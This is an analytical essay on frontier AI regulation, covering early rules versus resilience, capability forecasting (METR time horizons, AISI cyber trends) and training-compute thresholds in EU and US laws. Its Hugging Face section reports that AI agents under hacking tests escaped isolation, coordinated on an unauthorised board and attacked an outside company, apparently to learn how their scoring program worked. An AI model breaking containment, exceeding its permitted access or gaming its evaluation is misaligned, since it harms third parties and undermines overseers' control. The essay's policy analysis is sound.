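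An early guess about a model's dangers can be wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that generated text, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam. It released larger versions over the following months, and when it published the full model that November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A legal threshold set at GPT-2's level of ability would now cover almost every language model in use.

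The alarm was exaggerated for GPT-2, but OpenAI had identified a real danger, only too early. Ball notes that models far weaker than Mythos already let attackers write convincing phishing emails to thousands of people at once. Because OpenAI had acted voluntarily, it could reverse its decision within nine months. Governments can take longer to reverse theirs. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. As Narayanan and Kapoor recount, court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

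One false alarm doesn't show how often such warnings are wrong, but it is a reason to prefer rules that expire or that officials can revise quickly, which Anderljung and colleagues also wanted.

### Compliance costs and incumbents

Large, established companies may welcome regulation because they can hire lawyers and testers to comply with new rules more easily than small rivals can. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and for a narrow exemption from antitrust law to let competitors discuss safety. A few days later Ferguson, the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together, they are asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*,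 he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar charge and said that a small group of commercially aligned companies could not be left to write the rules.

Ferguson had sounded less worried about competition a month earlier. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he called the rivalry among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling. Falling costs make it harder for incumbents to shut out rivals, although a costly enough licence could still keep them out.

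How much a rule protects incumbents depends on its design. The revenue threshold in California's SB 53, for example, puts the heavier duties on Anthropic and spares start-ups. A ban on open-weight models, by contrast, would protect large companies by removing some of their cheapest competition. The motives of a rule's supporters are a reason to examine its terms closely, but the public can need a rule even if a company profits from it.

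### The Hugging Face incident

Rules on uses would have been hard to apply to an attack in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts and shares AI models. An agent is a model set up to carry out tasks through software tools, and a developer can run many copies at once. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

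METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the main aim seemed to be learning how the test's scoring program worked. In late September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still described the incident as the most serious unexpected behaviour the company had seen, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026).

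The developer's own testing harmed an outside company, and no customer misused a product, so a rule on how banks or hospitals use AI would not have applied. Testing before release would not have helped either, because the testing itself caused the harm. The incident therefore poses a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that the risks of AI arise primarily from deployment rather than development.

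In The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct*, Ferguson rejects the idea of agents that "break loose" and suggests that the developers who instruct them should be liable. He also thinks the FTC's existing power over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. On 30 September the FTC confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others, though it has not said whether it has found any violation.

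Liability covers harm that happens without a user, and the prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to isolate their tests properly. But courts impose it only after the damage, and a developer can pay only what it has. Ferguson also says that reviews of recent incidents showed systems following their instructions. Even if that is true, it offers little reassurance, because a developer can tell agents to complete a hacking test without intending them to attack anyone outside it.

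Legislators could also define "use" to include a developer's own operation of a model, and then require secure conditions for hacking tests without restricting releases. However, a student experimenting with a small model does not need the same precautions as OpenAI, so legislators would still have to define the class of models or developers to which the requirement applies.

The incident does not show that the existing rules on models work well. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that state laws may be poorly equipped for similar events and that the EU's duty to report incidents has important limits. It argues that regulators should interpret that duty according to its purpose so that such incidents do not go unreported. Supporters of resilience can also cite the timeline, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI connected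 it to its own agents.

### Other replies to waiting

Resilience also takes preparation, and governments have done little of it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate and many organisations to improve their defences, and that the US government is not known for doing this well. In May 2026 they could point to no concrete federal action, even on measures both sides support, such as auditing. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under deep uncertainty, makes the general point that "delay carries its own risks". If federal inaction continues, waiting will leave the public with neither limits on models nor stronger defences.

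Former FTC chair Lina Khan expects little from companies' voluntary efforts to fill the gap. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she calls self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and asks Congress to act.

Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts much of the policy but rejects the comparison with electricity. It argues that AI may stop resembling earlier technologies even if its effects are gradual at first. It still opposes slowing the development of defensive capabilities, because adversaries would keep improving their means of attack. A person can therefore expect AI to be far more disruptive than Narayanan and Kapoor do and still prefer resilience to limits on models.

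### Evidence that would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the speed of adoption as a key measure, so they would have to reconsider if organisations rapidly gave AI control of consequential tasks without the usual checks. They oppose limits on hacking abilities unless the balance shifts from defenders to attackers. There would be strong evidence of such a shift if successful attacks on hospitals and power grids showed a lasting rise after their operators had received the same tools as the attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor also advise policymakers to be ready to change course. The Hugging Face incident already weakens their claim that development matters less than deployment, although one incident can't show how common such harm will be.

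The case for early rules would weaken if developers' forecasts of new abilities proved reliable, if safeguards held up for years against outside attackers, or if dangerous abilities spread widely and little harm followed. If Epoch AI is right about how fast capabilities spread, open-weight models should match Mythos Preview's hacking ability by about April 2027. If attacks then cause no more damage than before, people who wanted to restrict such models will have to explain why. They could reply that Project Glasswing had time to repair the most important software only because Anthropic held the model back.

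## Whether the next generation can be foreseen

Wildavsky preferred resilience only for dangers that experts cannot predict well, so the dispute over early rules depends partly on how well anyone can predict the next generation of models. A law that requires the developers of the largest models to test them and report the results depends only on the prediction that models will improve. A government that wants testers and safeguards ready in time also needs to know when models will reach a given level. Legislators who want to list the dangerous abilities in the law itself need to know which new abilities models will have. Forecasters have recently predicted general improvement well, dates poorly, and particular abilities with mixed success.

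### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Its training error, or loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Perplexity is a more intuitive way to express the loss, and a model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

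Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to the results of past training runs. A typical one is

L(C) = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants estimated from small runs. With this formula a developer can roughly calculate the loss of a much larger run before paying for it. But the formula has no term for hacking or chemistry, so the developer still doesn't know what a model with that loss will be able to do.

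In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use the logarithm of perplexity as a shared measure of progress, and OpenAI published its own figures. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and could do far more. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces during those years, and its chart may not correct for that. Mowshowitz attributes most of the progress in that period to post-training, which the measure leaves out. He also quotes the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

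### The general trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, which is 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In a later analysis, Epoch AI put the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

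Scores have risen steadily, as a simple extrapolation shows. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 eleven months later, a rise of about 15 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-5 gives the following predictions for later record-holders.

| Model | Release | Predicted score | Epoch's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 166, later 169 |
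| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 169 | 174 |

Nobody could have made exactly this forecast in August 2025, because it starts from scores that Epoch estimated later. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, confirm that Fable 5.2 is above the earlier trend but caution that it is "just one data point".

The same method would have failed a year or so earlier. In April 2024 the best model scored 128, and adding 8 points a year would have given 138 by August 2025, but GPT-5 scored 150. In between, developers had learned to train models to reason, which no one could have predicted from the earlier scores. Legislators can therefore safely assume that models will improve, but not that the current pace will last.

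### When models will reach a given level

A score of 160 doesn't correspond to any particular danger. METR's time horizon comes closer to describing what a model can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed at a chosen rate, usually 50%.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve can be written as

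p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore means even odds on a task that takes a person two hours, although the model itself usually finishes much faster. METR compares the person to a new hire or freelancer, because an employee who already knows the project would be quicker.

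Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Estimates of how fast the horizon doubles depend on the period measured. In March 2025 METR calculated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results for 80% reliability since late 2024.

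Suppose a government wants safeguards in place before a model has even odds of completing a task that takes an expert a 40-hour week. Opus 4.6's horizon is estimated at 12 hours. From there, models would reach 40 hours in about 12 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, 7 months at AISI's rate and 5 months at the 89-day rate. The 12-hour estimate is also uncertain, with a METR confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If the true figure is 5 hours, the government would have about a year at AISI's rate, but if it is 66 hours, Opus 4.6 has already passed the 40-hour mark.

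More data has not removed the problem, because the best models now solve most of METR's hardest tasks. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moves by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which the analysis could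 not test.

A doubling in task length may also not mean the same increase in difficulty at every length. Marcus objected to using human time as the measure of difficulty in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025). Fithian tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models, but elsewhere difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Marcus's objection holds better for the short tasks that models mastered by 2024 than for the long ones that matter now.

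### The cyber estimates

AISI makes similar estimates for hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests in which models have to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest. It requires 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's usual one. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text), which keeps results comparable but understates what models can do. When any single model was left out, the pre-Mythos estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The February figure was therefore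 a fair description of past progress, but it failed as a forecast within a few months.

With a doubling time of 4.7 months instead of 8, an agency that expected to have 24 months before three further doublings would have 14. AISI does not know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are an isolated jump or part of a faster trend, and it says it cannot tell from its evidence when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

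### Forecasters' errors

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on a study of Anthropic's internal data that METR published in November 2026. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks. METR roughly estimates that 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research.

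Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the study included models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which left out the newest of them, was 1.7. Forecasts based only on public models start from out-of-date data.

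Several informed people had expected slower progress. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, also said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

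Other forecasters have expected too much. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own work. From June to October 2026, the real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time lengthened far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. Epoch AI found a similar gap in November when it gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff. Its *Our latest work* reports that none of the models met Epoch's standard for an employee.

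These findings are compatible, because benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work hard. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely penalize mistakes. Experts can therefore underestimate progress on benchmarks while others overestimate how useful the same models are in an office. Hacking may resemble the benchmarks more than most office work does, since an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked. But AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so its results don't show how models would do against well-defended companies.

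### Which abilities will appear

Trends in one ability are little help in predicting the next. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone looking at benchmark scores in 2013. They could perhaps have estimated speech-recognition scores for 2015, but they could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

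A general score can also mislead regulators about a specific skill. Jaeho Lee divided Epoch's index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 points to 164, and set a record in mathematics, but it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A regulator who knew only the overall scores would have picked the wrong model to examine first for programming skill.

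Experts have done better at naming broad fields of danger. Ball notes that people had discussed and forecast expert-level hacking by AI for years, and that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 featured it prominently for that reason. Anderljung and colleagues had named biological weapons two years earlier. A law can therefore reasonably require developers to test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. It can't reliably specify in advance which attack a model will be able to carry out, and a new ability may not arrive with a new release. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to solve a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

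### Whether Mythos Preview was on trend

Ball wrote in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was "right about on trend" for its size and training compute. METR's measurements broadly support this. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's series, the doubling time fell only slightly, from 4.2 months to 4.

In AISI's own hacking tests, however, Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Even if the best model that month had a horizon twice as long, doubling every 4.7 months would have raised it to only about 80 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that it was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.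 Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginner-level tasks.

Steady general progress can produce a jump like this. If a model must succeed at all 32 steps of an attack, a 90% chance of success at each step gives it about a 3% chance of completing the attack. A 98% chance at each step gives it about a 52% chance. In real attacks, steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry, but the example shows how a modest improvement in reliability can make an almost useless attacker dangerous.

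Ball's claim also depends on knowing the model's size and compute. Someone with Anthropic's training plans could have made a good guess at the model's general ability. Outsiders rarely see such plans, so a model can perform as its developer expected and still surprise a government.

It is less clear whether progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace, or whether it has accelerated generally. Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone could support a single jump, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up is evidence for his view. If he is right, extrapolating from the years before Mythos will give dates that are too late.

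Governments can also foresee a danger in general terms without preparing adequately for it, as American officials did. The Action Plan had raised the issue nine months earlier, but the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve still called an urgent meeting of bank leaders after the announcement. The British government misjudged the pace as well. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that cyber capabilities were advancing "much faster than we expected".

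### Asking developers for dates

Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers should count projections and simulations as evidence, along with harms that have already happened. The European Union asks developers for some such projections in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories define risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do. For each risk with such tiers, they estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

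A signatory may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and forecasts made with other developers. It must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. The EU's AI Office receives the full safety framework. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so the public may never see the dates.

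The duty falls on developers, who have the best information because they know their training plans and can test unreleased models. But even they may have little warning. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold that Anthropic set for itself, which it will cross when the use of AI doubles the pace of its progress. Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring everything its AI does inside the company. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. METR estimated that the speed-up in October was about twofold, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thought Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already.

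A developer may also prefer to forecast a late date if reaching the next tier would oblige it to pay for new safeguards or delay a release. The AI Office could check for this by comparing past forecasts with what happened. A probability distribution would help more than a single date, because officials could prepare for the early end of the range. If a developer gave a 20% chance of reaching the next tier within six months, and the safeguards took a year to build, work on them should already have begun.

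## Defining the class by training compute

Developers can't reliably predict when their models will develop a dangerous ability, but they know before a training run starts roughly how much computation it will use. Legislators in the United States and the European Union have therefore mostly defined frontier models by training compute.

### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, admit that compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the risk it poses. They still defend using it because a regulator first needs a simple way to decide which models to examine more closely. Developers can calculate compute easily and estimate it before training. A company that rents out computing power can confirm the figure without revealing the developer's secrets. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold leaves out universities and most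 small companies.

Heim and Koessler also think a training compute threshold is hard to cheat. A developer that cuts its compute to stay below the threshold will usually end up with a weaker and less risky model, so the regulator loses little. That argument assumes that training methods stay the same. When methods improve, a developer can stay below the threshold without ending up with a weaker model, even if it never meant to avoid the law. They reply that methods improve gradually.

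Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues make much the same case in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Heim is a co-author). They also suggest that, even where no law sets a threshold, a court could treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer should have foreseen some harm.

Both papers give compute a limited role. Pistillo and colleagues call a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Heim and Koessler would use compute to determine which developers must notify the government and test their models, and then use the test results to determine which safeguards those developers need. Some precautions could start as soon as a model crosses the threshold, but the developer should be able to drop them if they prove unnecessary.

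### How a developer estimates compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two methods. For a large language model of the common "dense" type, in which every parameter helps to process every token, the formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and then about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter.

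One of the Commission's examples is a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 1/130 of the EU threshold of 10^25 operations and 1/1,300 of the American threshold of 10^26. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) puts the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. With that much data, a dense model needs about 110 billion parameters to reach 10^25 and about 1.1 trillion to reach 10^26.

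The other method estimates compute from hardware use. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the number of seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. In another of the Commission's examples, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours on chips that can perform 300 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

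The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. This margin is small compared with the growth of the largest training runs, whose compute has increased about fourfold a year. At that rate, it grows by 30% in a little over two months.

A bigger question is which compute to include in the total. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training. Researchers had fitted the scaling laws to pre-training, and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) usually added only about 1% more compute. Developers also fine-tune the same model so often that they would have to keep remeasuring its compute if fine-tuning counted.

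EU legislators chose to count more compute. As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer uses a model to generate 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute for safety tests does not count, nor does compute for failed experiments from which researchers only gained knowledge.

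Training models to reason has since made post-training a larger share of total compute, which strengthens the case for the broader count. A model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and a tenth as much post-training, the ratio in Epoch AI's illustration, totals about 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. It falls under an American rule that counts everything but not under one that counts only pre-training. Under the broader count, a model can also cross the threshold after release if its developer keeps training it.

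In the EU, a provider must estimate its training compute before the main pre-training run begins. If it expects to cross 10^25 floating-point operations, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring its total in case the plan changes.

### The figures in the laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP, in October 2023. According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had yet crossed it. The order's main definition described dangerous abilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The order also told the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions for reporting, and the compute figure was a placeholder that determined who had to report until the department did so.

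Three states have since adopted the 10^26 threshold, starting with California in SB 53. New York's governor signed a rewritten version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as closely tracking California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, would put the same figure into federal law.

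| Measure | Status | Threshold | Compute that counts | Effect of crossing the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 | Rescinded in January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Training; the order did not mention later modification | Developer reports to the federal government |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP | All compute that adds to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and private synthetic data | Model presumed to pose systemic risk, unless the provider rebuts this |
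| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 FLOP | Original training plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Model is a frontier model |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted | 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Model is a frontier model |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Model is a frontier model |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | 10^26 FLOP | Same, but with "substantial" modifications | Model would be a frontier model |

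The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the others, but a provider can contest its model's classification. It has to show that the model is an exception and is less capable than the most advanced models, for example with actual or forecast benchmark scores. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds 10^25, so a provider should have an easier case if its model is just over the threshold than if it is at 10^26. The provider can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, and it has to comply with the rules while the Commission decides.

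The American laws have no such procedure. A harmless model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP counts as a frontier model, while a dangerous one trained with 9 × 10^25 does not. Wrongly including a model places a fairly small burden on its developer, however. Under the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, every developer of a frontier model must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, and report serious safety incidents. The heavier duties apply only to developers with large revenues.

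No law defines the class by compute alone. In New York, a frontier model must also be a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A chess program would not qualify, however much compute its training used. The Commission likewise excludes models that can only forecast the weather or transcribe speech.

This requirement leaves a gap that Executive Order 14110 had partly filled. The order set a threshold for models trained mainly on biological data a thousand times lower than its general one, because a small specialised model might still help someone design a pathogen. None of the later measures in the table has an equivalent. A specialised biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP would fall below the state laws' compute thresholds and would probably be too narrow for them. Heim and Koessler expected other rules to deal with some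 of these models.

Counting later modifications also raises the question of who becomes responsible when one company fine-tunes another's model. Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and trains it a little more. The modified model's total compute is above the threshold. But New York defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to cross the threshold, so the start-up appears not to qualify. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that preceded the final law, has similar wording.

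### How SB 1047 tried to keep its line current

The drafters of SB 1047 tried two ways of stopping a compute threshold from going out of date. Every version of the bill used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. One of the two ways was a clause, added in the state Senate's version of May 2024, on models expected to perform as well as one trained on that much compute "in 2024". Developers would have judged performance by commonly used benchmarks. The clause would have kept covering models of that ability even if better methods let developers train them with far less compute.

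The clause would have been hard to apply. According to Maldonado, the first model to pass 10^26 was Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. No model released in 2024 could therefore serve as the reference, and developers would have had to estimate how such a model would have scored. They would also have needed benchmarks that still separated strong models from weak ones years later, but leading models tend to reach near-maximum scores quickly.

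Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the state Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the performance clause and added a cost floor. A newly trained model had to exceed 10^26 FLOP and also cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the performance clause and the cost floor guard against opposite errors. The clause made the class larger by admitting models that fell below the compute threshold. Because the cost floor applied in addition to that threshold, it could only make the class smaller.

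In 2024 the $100 million floor excluded nothing, because any run of 10^26 FLOP cost more than that. It would have started to exclude models as computing became cheaper. Suppose such a run had cost exactly $100 million and prices then fell by 30% a year. After three years the same run would cost about $34 million, and a developer would have to use about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP to reach the floor, almost three times the original compute threshold.

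From 2027 a state agency could have reset the compute figure. The $100 million figure was set in the statute, so only the legislature could have changed it.

### Why one number cannot serve two aims

Algorithmic efficiency is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. A simple example shows what it does to a fixed threshold. Assume that a dangerous ability first appears in the largest model of its day, which took 10^26 FLOP to train. Each year after that, better methods divide the compute needed for the same ability by three, and the largest training run grows fivefold. After t years:

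compute needed for the same ability = 10^26 / 3^t

largest training run = 10^26 × 5^t

The table also includes a faster case, in which efficiency improves tenfold a year.

| Years later | Same ability, efficiency 3× a year | Same ability, efficiency 10× a year | Largest run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
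| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 1.25 × 10^28 |

After three years of the slower efficiency gains, developers can reproduce the dangerous ability with 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, while the largest run uses 1.25 × 10^28, over 3,000 times as much. A single threshold therefore can't cover every model with that ability and also cover only models near the frontier. The first goal requires lowering the threshold to 3.7 × 10^24, and the second requires raising it to 1.25 × 10^27 if "near the frontier" means using at least a tenth of the largest run's compute.

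Leaving the threshold at 10^26 FLOP achieves neither aim. After three years of better methods, a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP should be about as capable as one that would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. Researchers call this adjusted figure "effective compute". The rule would therefore miss models far stronger than the one that first worried its drafters. It would also cover models that hardly count as frontier models any more, because they were trained with less than a hundredth of the compute of the largest.

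In the faster case, training a model with the ability takes only 10^23 FLOP after three years. The Commission uses this figure as a rough guide to whether a language model is general-purpose, so a threshold low enough to cover models with the ability would also cover nearly every general-purpose model. A tenfold gain every year would be very fast, but Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning methods of late 2024 brought one gain of about that size.

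The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP gives regulators some extra time. The training compute needed for an ability that first takes 10^26 FLOP falls below 10^25 after about 25 months at the slower rate and after 12 months at the faster one.

The growth of the largest runs is just as uncertain. At the fourfold rate that Heim and Koessler report, the largest run after three years would be 6.4 × 10^27 instead of 1.25 × 10^28. Growth could also slow, but even if it stopped, a regulator who wanted to keep covering the dangerous ability would still have to lower the threshold every year.

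Heim and Koessler therefore leave open whether a threshold should rise or fall. Better efficiency is a reason to lower it. Evidence that the models just above it pose little risk is a reason to raise it, and so is an influx of small developers who can suddenly afford to cross it. They add that the right level depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks. The FRONTIER Act bill would let officials raise its compute figure but not lower it, so they could keep the class small but could not extend it if models trained with less compute gained a dangerous ability.

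### How many models cross the lines

Kumar and Manning's projections imply that the yearly number of new models above 10^25 FLOP will more than double between 2025 and 2028. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which means the total would nearly double every year.

Maldonado objects that a compute threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred. She thinks this will burden developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and she worries that the rule will no longer focus on exceptional models.

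How serious this is depends on how much work each additional model creates. In New York, a large developer writes one safety framework for all its frontier models. It must also publish a report for each new model, but it can include this in a technical document it may be publishing anyway. A developer's tenth covered model therefore adds much less paperwork than its first. The EU imposes heavier duties on each model, and the Commission must also assess every attempt to rebut the presumption. The EU's compute threshold is also lower, so the number of covered models will grow sooner there.

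Lowering a threshold to keep covering models with a dangerous ability would bring even more models under the law. A threshold of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP would cover every model above 10^25 FLOP and an unknown number between the two values.

### What training compute leaves out

In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker criticised compute thresholds more broadly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her as arguing that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. One reason is that a model's abilities also depend on how people run it after training.

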